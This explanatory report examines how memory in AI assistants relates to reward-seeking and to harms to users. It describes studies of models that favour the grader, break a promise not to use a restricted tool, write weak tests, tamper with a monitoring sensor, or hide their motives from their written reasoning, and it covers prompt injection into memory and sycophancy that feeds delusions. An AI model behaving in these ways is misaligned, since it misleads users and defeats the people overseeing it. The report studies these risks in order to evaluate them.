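grader gap = rate when the grader prefers the feature − rate when the grader prefers its opposite

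A model that follows its users would have a negative gap, and a model that follows the grader would have a positive one. The researchers used training to teach these beliefs, rather than stating them in the prompt, because a model might recognise such a statement as a test.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applied this test to several stages of a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. On coding style, the model sided more with the grader at later stages, while the gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed that tool to finish the task. The paper reports how often the model broke the promise, with each rate based on about 300 trials.

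| Stage of training | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The researchers checked the method on models that others had trained to cheat on tests. On one coding feature, the gap for gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 points to 86 after that training. It rose far less for Kimi K2.5, which had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

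The late o3 result is strong evidence about that training run, but perhaps not about reinforcement learning in general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developer has published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The replication was one person's course project and used a different model and training run, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result.

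Neither study involved memory. A model that cares only about its score for the current session should give reply A, so where the episode boundary falls matters more when models are more reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or wants it in order to avoid modification or gain influence later. Only the second kind of model would have a motive to use memory across sessions, and their measure doesn't distinguish between the two.

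Their results also suggest that a model's beliefs about the grader could matter as much as what the grader actually scores. If the model believed that the grader also scored next week's session, it might give reply B even though training had only ever scored one session. The same method could test this, using one set of articles that describes a grader scoring only the current chat and another that describes a grader also scoring the next one.

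### How a habit spreads without a reward

A habit can become more common in training because it tends to appear alongside something that earns reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads through a population. In the simplest case, where replies multiply in proportion to their reward,

change in the habit's share = Cov(habit, reward) / average reward

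where Cov, the covariance, is positive if replies with the habit tend to earn more. Suppose half of an assistant's replies leave a note about the user, and these average 10.5 points in the current session because careful replies tend to include notes. The rest average 9.5. The covariance is 0.25 and the average reward is 10, so the share of replies with notes rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent in one round. The next session's score plays no part.

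*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* demonstrates the effect in a small simulation. A trait that the reward function ignored spread when it accompanied higher quality and declined when it accompanied lower quality. The trait's share couldn't change if no available action showed it. This qualifies the distinction between means and reward. A model trained without a memory tool can't leave notes during training, so training can't strengthen a note-writing habit. Once a developer adds the tool to training, both good and bad note-writing habits can spread, even if the reward covers only one session.

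Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis, that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

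The prediction matters for memory if developers train assistants on many kinds of work and also reward them for how later sessions go. A note that makes a user less demanding could help an assistant earn reward on business plans, essays and recipes, while a note about a peanut allergy helps only with food. This is an inference from the framework, whose creators have tested it on reinforcement learning in general. Testing the inference would require an experiment with assistants that keep notes.

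### Was the reset ever a safeguard?

The reset was a by-product of how chatbots worked, not a deliberate safety measure, but it limited how far an assistant could build on a bad habit. A 2023 chatbot that flattered a user on Monday had no notes it could use to make Tuesday's user easier to please.

A model can also have long-term aims without any memory. *Scheming AIs* points out that goals don't naturally come with a time limit. A model that learns to solve mathematics problems may still care whether a problem gets solved after its allotted five minutes. Every session runs on the same weights, so such an aim would be present each time, even without notes.

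Training pushes against long-term aims when they reduce reward. In Carlsmith's example, the model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within the next century. The letter scores badly, and training makes such letters less likely. With memory, a model can act on a long-term aim by writing a one-line note, which takes a few tokens and may not lower the current score at all. In that case, training doesn't penalise the note. This is a better reason to worry about memory than the idea that memory creates long-term aims.

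### Can people read the notes?

Notes might make assistants easier to oversee. As long as the weights stay fixed, an assistant can pass information to its next session only through stored data, and when that data is text, people can read, search or delete it. If the assistant learned about the user through its weights, nobody could look up what it had learned. A developer could also run the next session with and without a particular note and compare the replies.

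That advantage depends on someone being able to recognise a bad note. A note such as "Prefers encouragement to long lists of objections" looks like a considerate record of what a user wants, and it may be true. The harm appears only in later sessions, when the assistant stops mentioning serious flaws in the user's plans. Users also can't check notes they aren't shown, and ChatGPT's memory summary sometimes leaves notes out.

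Evidence from models' written reasoning suggests that reading what they write will not reveal all reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues examined two stages of o3 on tests designed to reveal this behaviour. The models wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but acted to please it in 39 to 42 per cent, so they sometimes acted to please it without mentioning it. An assistant can do without written reasoning more easily than memory notes, because it relies on them in its next session. But a note only has to say what the assistant should do, not why.

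### Long work without long episodes

The most practical objection is that useful work often takes a long time. An agent that spends a week on a program has to prepare on Monday for what it will need on Friday, and a developer who refuses to reward that preparation may get a worse agent. Carlsmith accepts that developers may well use very long episodes for such tasks, which would reduce the reassurance that short episodes provide.

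MONA, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, is an attempt to get useful preparation without long episodes, by rewarding a step for its expected usefulness but never for its later results. The researchers tested the method in three settings where ordinary reinforcement learning can teach a trick that takes several steps:

- In test-driven development, a language model writes the tests for a program and then the program itself. It can make the second step easier by writing tests that check too little.
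- In a loan-application task, a language model can pass information to its own later step in a form that the overseer doesn't understand.
- In a gridworld, a simple game played on squares, an agent can interfere with the sensor that monitors it.

MONA reduced these tricks. The weak tests are the closest parallel to memory, because the model leaves something behind that makes its next step easier to score well on. But each of the three settings covers a single task, and none involves a user who returns after a week.

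In the business plan example, the method would give reply B its 9 points for the current session, adjusted up or down by the overseer's judgment of the note. Next week's 12 points would not count. She could approve a note about the user's industry and mark down the one about encouragement. The method works only to the extent that she can predict what a note will do. If she likes the note about encouragement as much as the user does, she will reward it herself.

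If overseers have good foresight, even short episodes may train a model to plan for the long term. *Scheming AIs* considers a company that rewards a model today for actions that seem likely to raise the company's long-term profit. If the overseers judge those actions well enough, the model that earns the most reward may be one that aims at long-term profit. The company may want such a model, but it could no longer cite the short episodes as a reason to think the model doesn't plan past them.

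## What harms have been traced to memory?

In the business-plan example, a stored note made an assistant go easier on its user. Experiments have found much the same in real models. When given notes about a user, several models side with her more often, even when she is wrong. Many also bring up stored facts where they don't belong. The evidence is strongest for these two harms because researchers compared the same models with and without memory. People have also blamed memory for delusions and suicides, which are far worse harms, but the evidence is mostly press reports and lawsuits in which memory is one of several possible causes.

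### Sycophancy with and without a profile

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students at American colleges use a research chatbot for two weeks for anything they would normally ask a language model. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then presented ten personal conflicts to five models. They had adapted the conflicts from Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and each conflict ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong.

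Each model answered with no background, with a student's whole conversation, and with a memory profile distilled from that conversation. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without background | Change with whole conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
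| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three of the five models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it came from. This may be partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than what the model knows about the user. Their experiment therefore measures the effect of a memory feature as a whole, but cannot separate out the effect of the stored facts. A longer context alone also raised the rate in some models, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini when the researchers filled the context window with unrelated conversations.

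The researchers had to build their own memory profiles because companies don't offer their chatbots' memory features through the interface outside programmers use, so ChatGPT's or Gemini's real memory could do better or worse. The result for GPT 5.1 suggests that a developer can avoid the effect, at least for this kind of question.

### What software leaves out of its notes

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Writer studied how notes could do more damage than the chat they summarise. They took 598 questions on science, medicine and moral dilemmas, and for each one generated a conversation in which a user expresses a mistaken belief that points to the wrong answer. They then asked the model the questions and, among those it had answered correctly without any background, counted how often it switched to the user's wrong answer.

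The model received either the whole earlier chat or notes made from it by one of three commercial memory systems. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chat | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes by Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes by MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes by Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

All five models in the study became more sycophantic with memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of sycophancy rose from 1.6 per cent with the chat to 40.2 per cent with Mem0's notes. With those notes, GPT-5.2 got 55.7 per cent of the moral dilemmas right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

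The main fault seems to be in the step that extracts notes. If a user states a mistaken belief and the assistant explains why it is wrong, the software may store the belief and drop the explanation. Mem0 kept an average of 1.3 notes from each moral conversation, or about 47 tokens. Criticism of the user's mistake in an earlier chat barely lowered Mem0's sycophancy rate unless the user said they agreed with it. The rate was 43.7 per cent when the assistant had supported the mistake, 42.1 per cent when it had criticised it, and 6.9 per cent when the user had accepted the criticism. Zep kept more of the assistant's side, and criticism lowered its rate from 24.8 to 15.7 per cent.

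In the same experiment, when the user's belief was correct, the notes corrected 72 to 87 per cent of the model's wrong answers to moral dilemmas. On science and medicine they corrected about 40 per cent, roughly as many as the whole chat did. The notes pull the model towards the user's opinion, which helps an expert but harms someone with a misconception.

This controlled comparison isolates the memory system more cleanly than the student experiment does. But language models wrote the conversations, and real users may state their mistakes less clearly. The problem looks fixable. Bensal and colleagues reduced it substantially by including the assistant's replies in the material for the notes or by storing a summary of the conversation. The system still recalled facts at least as well as before.

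*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) also found that many memory systems produced more sycophancy than giving the model the full dialogue. GPT-4o mini sided with the user against objective facts in 37 per cent of cases with the full dialogue and 47 per cent with the memory system Mem0.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

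OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also wrote that it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, "although we don't have evidence that it broadly increases it".

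Outsiders can't tell from this account how much memory contributed. The timing suggests that it wasn't the main cause. ChatGPT had been able to draw on paying users' past chats since 10 April, two weeks before the update, and OpenAI ended the episode by restoring an earlier model, without withdrawing that feature. The later experiments do show an increase from memory in most of the models tested, but none tested ChatGPT's own memory system.

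### Facts in the wrong place

An assistant can also use a true memory at the wrong moment. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, mentioned his divorce to ChatGPT while planning summer travel. He told The Wall Street Journal that for months afterwards it steered unrelated conversations back to his marriage. Dupré's *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?* retells his story and that of a British immigrant to whom ChatGPT kept recommending British-style pubs. These are anecdotes, but memory is a likely cause, since the users recognised details they had given in earlier chats.

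In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether 18 models leave memories unused when they should. They gave each model a list of 4 to 16 memories about an invented user, followed by a question. In 200 cases, some memories concerned a part of the user's life unrelated to the question. Another 200 cases tested whether stored beliefs made the model agree with the user, and in 100 the model needed a memory to answer well.

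| Model | Used an irrelevant memory | Deferred to a stored belief | Failed to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

The worst leaks occurred when models used memories about education to answer questions about health. GPT-4o rarely used an irrelevant memory, but it failed to use a helpful one more than half the time, so it may have made little use of the memory list at all. Claude Opus 4.5 used irrelevant memories somewhat more often than GPT-4o but almost never failed to use a helpful one, which suggests that a model can use memories well without bringing them into every answer.

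Two features of the test make the failure rates look high. The researchers ran an automatic search for combinations of memories and questions that reliably made models fail. They also counted a case in the first two columns as a failure if any one of three replies failed. If each reply to a case fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in three is

1 − (1 − p)³

This reaches 53 per cent when p is 22 per cent. A model with the median score for irrelevant memories therefore misused them in between 22 and 53 per cent of single replies, depending on how much the cases differ in difficulty. Pulipaka and colleagues think their sycophancy cases come close to the risk in real use, but these cases went through the same search for failures. The figures are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how often an ordinary user meets the problem.

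The test isolates memory as a cause. Swapping the memories at random between cases reduced leakage by a factor of 2 to 12, and switching memory off substantially reduced sycophancy.

Filtering memories reduces these harms, but it also keeps helpful memories from the model. The researchers tried passing on only memories close enough in meaning to the question. Under the strictest filter, leakage fell from 50 per cent to zero and sycophancy from 88 to 14 per cent. But failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20 to 97 per cent, almost the same as having no memory. The researchers got a better compromise by instructing the model to judge each memory's relevance and never to treat the user's opinions as fact.

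Outdated memories also cause errors. In *MemSyco-Bench*, a small model, Qwen3-8B, relied on outdated information in 56 per cent of the relevant cases when it had the full dialogue, and in 65 per cent when it used a memory system called A-Mem, even though A-Mem improved its average accuracy. The full dialogue also contained the newer facts, so much of the problem is that the model doesn't favour them over the old ones.

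Researchers have studied privacy less. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) identifies only two tests aimed directly at memories that leak between subjects. They are PersistBench and CIMemories, which checks whether a model reveals personal details in settings where they don't belong. Outsiders can also plant false entries in an assistant's memory, which can distort later chats.

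### Does memory change the user?

All these experiments measure the model's replies. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of memory's effects on people, run at Google DeepMind with 992 participants. Each person discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot kept nothing between sessions, another's received a growing summary of earlier conversations, and the third's received a profile based on a questionnaire.

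How competent, useful and close participants found the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. This is evidence against the idea that memory is what makes people feel attached to a chatbot, at least in the first week. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and what they shared about themselves, and these effects differed between the two kinds of profile.

The random assignment isolates the effect of memory well, but the trial provides little evidence about the severe cases in the news, because five short sessions on set topics are very different from months of heavy use. The model had also escalated the emotional tone of conversations in a pilot, so the researchers changed its instructions in all three groups to prevent this. That was right for the participants, but it removed a behaviour that might have interacted with memory.

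An earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, which Akbulut and colleagues summarise, found that access to past chats made people more likely to see an AI system as a friend than as a tool, but had no effect on their social and emotional health.

Users also notice a benefit from memory. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) compared two stress-management chatbots, one of which remembered readings from the user's wearable device. About 41 per cent of its users praised its tailored replies, compared with 14 per cent of the other chatbot's users. Both groups found their chatbot about equally easy to use and wanted it to remember more of their conversations.

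### Delusions in one long chat

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He spent 300 hours with ChatGPT over 21 days and asked it more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and it reassured him each time. The New York Times published his story in August 2025, and DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints it.

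The growing text of a single chat could have sustained the delusion, and so could memory that carried part of the story into new chats. The evidence is stronger for the text of a single chat. The newspaper gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of Brooks's conversation, each with fewer than 20 messages. Both continued much as ChatGPT had, without any memory of earlier chats. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which models conversations of this kind, finds that a chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier statements can sustain a false belief.

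Later that month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that violates its safeguards. The statement is about long conversations, so it would also apply to a chatbot with no memory.

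### Delusions across chats

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed Brooks's transcript, suggested that memory could make the problem worse. "Because when you start a fresh chat, it's actually not fresh," she told the newspaper. The newspaper also reported that a recent rise in accounts of delusional chats seemed to coincide with the introduction of memory.

The dates fit Brooks's case less well. The newspaper puts the launch of cross-chat memory in February 2025, but OpenAI gives 10 April for paying users and 3 June for free users. Brooks was on the free plan when he asked his first question about pi in early May, and he subscribed during the first week. Eight hours after that question, ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy". If OpenAI's dates are right, it could probably use only his saved memories at that point. Full access to his past chats may have prolonged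 the delusion, but it's unlikely to have started it.

Dupré reports similar suspicions from other families. Two men whose wives had come to believe in spiritual beings inside ChatGPT compared their experiences and found that both marriages had begun to break down after the April memory upgrade. Chad Nicholls, who was obsessed with ChatGPT for about six months, had told it about his abusive religious upbringing. The chatbot later took on a religious tone and kept returning to painful moments from his youth. The only explanation he could think of was long-term memory.

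These accounts deserve attention because users describe ChatGPT returning to things they had told it. But the sycophantic GPT-4o update came two weeks after the memory upgrade, so either could explain a crisis that began that spring. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT without such a crisis.

Researchers at Stanford ran harmful conversations through GPT-4o again and saw far fewer signs of delusion-linked behaviour than in the original transcripts. One possible reason is that the reruns lacked memory from other chats. A simpler explanation is that the researchers had selected conversations that went badly, and a second attempt will often go better by chance. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether memory contributed to the harm.

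### What the lawsuits allege

Several lawsuits allege that memory is part of a dangerous design. Tech Justice Law Project's *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) alleges that ChatGPT kept asking Brooks follow-up questions based on stored memories to hold his attention. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT stored details of his crisis, such as skipped meals, and used them to keep him engaged when it should have told him to take a break.

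The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, their complaint lists persistent memory and a humanlike style of conversation among the features meant to foster dependency. The complaint ties these features to GPT-4o's launch in 2024, when ChatGPT's only memory feature was the list of saved memories. The family of Austin Gordon, who also died by suicide, alleges that memory created "deeper intimacy", Dupré reports. Records of his last conversation show ChatGPT referring to earlier chats about his childhood. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (Tech Justice Law Project, June 2026) alleges that GPT-4o used intimate data about users to keep them "hooked and engaged".

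These complaints present only one side's case, and they challenge memory together with the chatbot's flattery and humanlike manner. A court could therefore find the whole design defective without deciding what memory contributed. In Gordon's case, though, there is direct evidence that ChatGPT used earlier chats in a harmful conversation, but whether it would have behaved better without them is unknown.

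OpenAI's public replies don't address memory specifically. The company told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that it extended its sympathies to the Raine family and was reviewing the filing. It has since retired GPT-4o and maintains that newer models are less sycophantic. OpenAI has also been accused of building ChatGPT to hold people's attention. Andrea Vallone, its safety research lead, told The New York Times in response that the company optimises for retention and doesn't want people to use ChatGPT for hours on end. Her answer leaves open the possibility that OpenAI rewards models for bringing users back.

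By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private lawsuits. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes new lawsuits by state attorneys general, who argue that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

### Which harms would a fresh session have prevented?

A fresh session would have prevented most of the misplaced facts. ChatGPT couldn't have brought Del Rosario's divorce into later chats if it had kept no record of it. A fresh session would also have removed the sycophancy that notes add, but not the sycophancy a model shows without them. GPT 4.1 Mini sided with the user in 73 per cent of the Reddit conflicts when it had no information about her. A fresh session also wouldn't have prevented the effects of the April 2025 update, which changed the model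 for every user in every chat.

The effect of resets on delusions is harder to judge. A reset can't interrupt a long chat unless the user opens a new one. Brooks broke free when he described his discovery to Gemini, which hadn't helped develop it and put the chance that it was true at "approaching 0%". A new ChatGPT session without memory might have given him the same answer weeks earlier, but he would have had to open one and explain the idea from the beginning. For some users, a reset can become part of the delusion. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that participants often feared that a developer would erase their "conscious" chatbot.

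A new chat with no record of earlier ones could harm someone at risk of suicide. If a user talks about suicide in one chat and then asks an ordinary-looking question in the next, the model can't take the earlier warning into account. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, short notes about serious warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time, separately from ordinary memory. In tests that spread the signs over several chats, the summaries and new training together improved safe responses by 39 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 per cent in cases of possible harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates and doesn't separate the effect of the summaries from that of the training.

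## What did developers say about safety when they launched memory?

OpenAI ran more than 4,000 evaluations of its safety summaries and published the average scores, but none of the five developers seems to have published comparable figures when launching memory itself. Anthropic tested memory for harmful effects on users, and Google listed many of the mistakes its system makes. Otherwise the announcements are mostly about privacy and users' control over their data. None apparently mentions whether memory could change what a model aims for or how far ahead it plans.

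The table covers eleven announcements from February 2024 to August 2026. For each, it lists the risks the company named, any safety test it reported, the figures or method it published, what it changed or restricted, and whether the company considered effects on the model's own aims.

| Launch | Risk named | Safety test | Figures or method | Change or restriction | Model's own aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
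| ChatGPT, saved memories (Feb 2024) | Privacy, bias, sensitive details | None described | None | No health details unless the user asks | Not considered |
| ChatGPT, past chats (Apr 2025) | None | None | None | Off switches, temporary chats | Not considered |
| ChatGPT, dreaming (June 2026) | Outdated or incorrect memories | None; three tests of usefulness | Usefulness scores | A summary that users can correct | Not considered |
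| Claude, companies (Sept 2025) | "New safety considerations", sensitive conversations | Promised for later | None | Workplaces first, separate projects | Not considered |
| Claude, subscribers (Oct 2025) | Harmful patterns, over-accommodation, evasion of safeguards | Yes | None in press quotations | "Targeted adjustments" | Not in press quotations |
| Claude, chat and Cowork (Aug 2026) | Sensitive topics | None | None | Sensitive topics off by default | Not considered |
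| Gemini, past chats (Aug 2025) | Privacy | None | None | Temporary chats | Not considered |
| Gemini, Personal Intelligence (Jan 2026) | Eight kinds of mistake, health, hidden instructions | Internal tests for mistakes | Examples only | Limits on health assumptions, off by default | Not considered |
| Copilot (Apr 2025) | Security and privacy, in general terms | None | None | Dashboard, opt-out | Not considered |
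| Microsoft 365 Copilot (July 2025) | Unwarranted assumptions | None | None | Saves only on clear intent | Not considered |
| Meta AI (Jan 2025) | None | None | None | No group chats, deletion | Not considered |

A company with "None" in the table may still have done safety work. Companies write launch posts to tell customers about a new feature, and they may run safety tests that they never publish, which outsiders can't evaluate.

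### Rules for sensitive details

When OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024, it acknowledged that the feature raised questions about what ChatGPT should remember and how it should use that information. It also said it was taking steps to "assess and mitigate biases", but didn't specify which biases it meant or what the steps were. One such bias might be giving a user different career advice once ChatGPT had stored her age or nationality. OpenAI said it started with a small group to learn how useful memory was.

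The one concrete safeguard was OpenAI's 2024 promise to steer ChatGPT away from saving details such as a health condition unless the user asked. OpenAI's help page *Your Year with ChatGPT* attributes this behaviour to training. Unlike an off switch, training protects people who never open the settings, but it can fail, and OpenAI gives no failure rate. By October 2026, OpenAI's main help page for memory warned that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it. The page advises users to review their settings and to use an unpersonalised temporary chat when they don't want ChatGPT to remember something. This advice is sound, but it leaves more to the user than the 2024 promise did.

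*Introducing Copilot Memory* (alliparrett, 2025), a July post on Microsoft's blog, explained that the company's workplace assistant would save a detail only if the user clearly intended it to. Copilot would save "I prefer Python for all data science tasks" but learn nothing from a request for a piece of Python code. This rule was meant to keep Copilot from making assumptions. Four months later, Microsoft began previewing a memory that infers details from chat history, which is hard to reconcile with the rule, so the July post alone now gives the wrong idea of what Copilot remembers.

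Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) mentions no risks. On a later help page, Meta says the assistant won't save unsafe or inappropriate details and may save details on "certain topics" only when the user explicitly asks. The page doesn't list those topics, so a user with diabetes can't tell from it whether health is one of them.

In October 2025 EPIC (2025), an American privacy group, argued that Meta had to assess, under the Federal Trade Commission's supervision, the privacy and security risks of using AI chats to choose posts and ads. It reasoned that people reveal more in a conversation than through ordinary online behaviour, including worries about their mental health and political views. The demand concerned advertising, not the assistant's memory, and it doesn't prove that Meta hadn't made its own assessment.

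### Dependence and over-accommodation

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is the safety report on the model that ChatGPT mainly used at the time. It warns that an assistant that completes tasks while storing and "remembering" key details has the potential to create "over-reliance and dependence". The passage describes no test of memory, but during early tests of the model, OpenAI had observed users talking as if they had formed a bond with it. One wrote, "This is our last day together." OpenAI considered such remarks harmless but wanted to investigate what might happen over longer periods, and it promised to study emotional reliance further.

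Microsoft presented a close relationship with Copilot as an attraction. Its *Your AI Companion*, signed by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, promises "a new kind of relationship with technology" in which Copilot learns the name of the user's dog and what keeps the user going to the gym. The part about memory mentions privacy and security but not the risk of users becoming dependent on Copilot.

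System cards report tests of models, so a company that upgrades memory without releasing a new model may not publish a new card. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI admitted that none of its pre-release model evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. It promised to add one, and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. OpenAI had let ChatGPT draw on past chats only two weeks before that update, so it probably had no sycophancy evaluation for the memory upgrade either.

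When Anthropic launched memory for companies in September 2025, it wrote that the feature "introduces new safety considerations". It had designed memory for work and to avoid sensitive conversations, and it promised to keep testing the feature before offering it to more people.

Individual subscribers got the feature six weeks later. BGR's *Claude Memory Is Now Available To Pro And Max Subscribers* quotes Anthropic's description of its tests, which covered sensitive wellbeing topics and unusual cases. Anthropic tested whether memory could "reinforce harmful patterns in conversations", for example if someone came back every evening to talk about eating less. It also checked whether Claude gave in too readily to what users wanted (over-accommodation), and for attempts to get round its safeguards, which a user might try by spreading a forbidden request over several chats.

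Engadget's *Claude can now compartmentalize as part of a major memory upgrade* quotes Anthropic as saying that tests showed some of Claude's responses "needed refinement" and that it made "targeted adjustments to how memory functions". None of the other ten announcements reports that a company tested memory for harm to users, found faults and changed the design before release.

Anthropic doesn't say in the quoted passages what it adjusted or how often Claude failed. If memory had made Claude too accommodating in 10 per cent of test conversations, Anthropic's description would fit a cut to 1 per cent or a cut to 8 per cent. Jain and colleagues found a large rise in sycophancy when they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a memory profile, but they built the profile themselves, so their result doesn't show whether Anthropic's adjustments worked.

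Anthropic's tests of its models don't fill this gap. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from the same autumn, has sections on child safety, political bias and multi-turn conversations. Multi-turn tests can show whether Claude gives in over the course of one conversation, but not necessarily what happens when notes from earlier conversations are in the context window from the start.

### Google's list of mistakes

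In August 2025, when Gemini began learning from past chats by default, Google compared it to "a partner who's already up to speed". It discussed privacy settings but no errors that memory might cause. Five months later Google was far more forthcoming about Personal Intelligence, which connects Gemini to a user's email and photos. The paper by Venkatachary describes eight kinds of mistake. Besides incomplete information and confused family roles, they include:

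- **Tunnel vision:** Gemini relies too heavily on something it has inferred about the user. Asked to plan a trip to Australia for someone who likes coffee shops, it may build the whole itinerary around them.
- **Other people's tastes:** A man buys heavy metal tickets for his brother's birthday, and Gemini suggests more concerts to him.
- **Mixed-up times:** Gemini treats a future application deadline as already past.
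- **Missed life changes:** It suggests an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left.
- **Unfinished business:** It recommends the sequel to a book that the user bought but returned the next day.
- **Forgotten corrections:** The user says she doesn't usually eat steak, and a week later Gemini suggests a steakhouse.

Gemini may miss corrections, which weakens Google's main remedy for the other problems. Woodward, who runs the Gemini app, gives the example of a father with hundreds of photos from a golf course. Gemini may conclude that he loves golf, when he is there because he loves his son, who plays. Woodward advises telling Gemini that it is wrong, but if it misses the correction, the father may have to repeat himself, which memory was supposed to prevent.

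Google also asks users to give over-personalised replies a thumbs down. That should work for the coffee-shop itinerary, because the mistake annoys the user, but users are less likely to flag a reply that flatters them. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI concluded that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

Venkatachary also reports work on prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in text the model will read. The risk grows when Gemini can search a user's inbox, because someone could email the user such an instruction. Google was still testing replies that display the user's own photos or create visual summaries from personal data, because it saw particular risks of inaccuracy in these replies. It planned to try them with selected testers before a wider release.

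Google describes its limit on unprompted assumptions about health only as an aim, and it doesn't report how often Gemini meets it.

Woodward says Google tested the system extensively, and Venkatachary mentions rigorous internal testing, but neither gives an error rate. Readers can't tell whether tunnel vision affects one reply in five or one in a thousand. Customers can still learn from the list what to look out for, so a recently divorced user, for example, would know to check Gemini's restaurant suggestions.

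### Two OpenAI projects, three weeks apart

OpenAI published the tests of its safety summaries on 14 May 2026 and announced the new version of dreaming on 4 June. Both systems use earlier chats to write notes about a user, but OpenAI measured them in very different ways.

In OpenAI's evaluation, the safety summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when the system should write a summary and how long ChatGPT should take it into account. OpenAI also checked for side effects in everyday chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

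To evaluate dreaming, OpenAI measured whether ChatGPT's replies made good use of what it had remembered. The Decoder reports that the 2024 design scored 41.5 per cent for factual recall and 31.4 per cent for following preferences. The 2026 design roughly doubled both scores. OpenAI lists correctness among the problems the new system addresses, but gives no score for how many statements in a user's profile are true. The announcement has no section on safety, and it refers readers to the help page on memory for more information.

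The safety summaries are good evidence that OpenAI was thinking about risks that span several chats. But they are separate from ChatGPT's main memory, so their scores don't measure how accurate a user's profile is or whether the profile makes ChatGPT more likely to agree with the user.

Even the published safety results are hard to interpret. In long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updates improved safe responses by 50 per cent. If that is a relative change, safe responses could have risen from 40 to 60 per cent, which would mean unsafe responses fell by a third, or from 60 to 90 per cent, which would mean they fell by three quarters.

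A comparable test of dreaming would not be hard to design. OpenAI could ask ChatGPT the same questions with and without a user's profile and count how often it wrongly sides with the user. Outside researchers have had to use imitation profiles, but OpenAI and its rivals can use the real profiles they hold.

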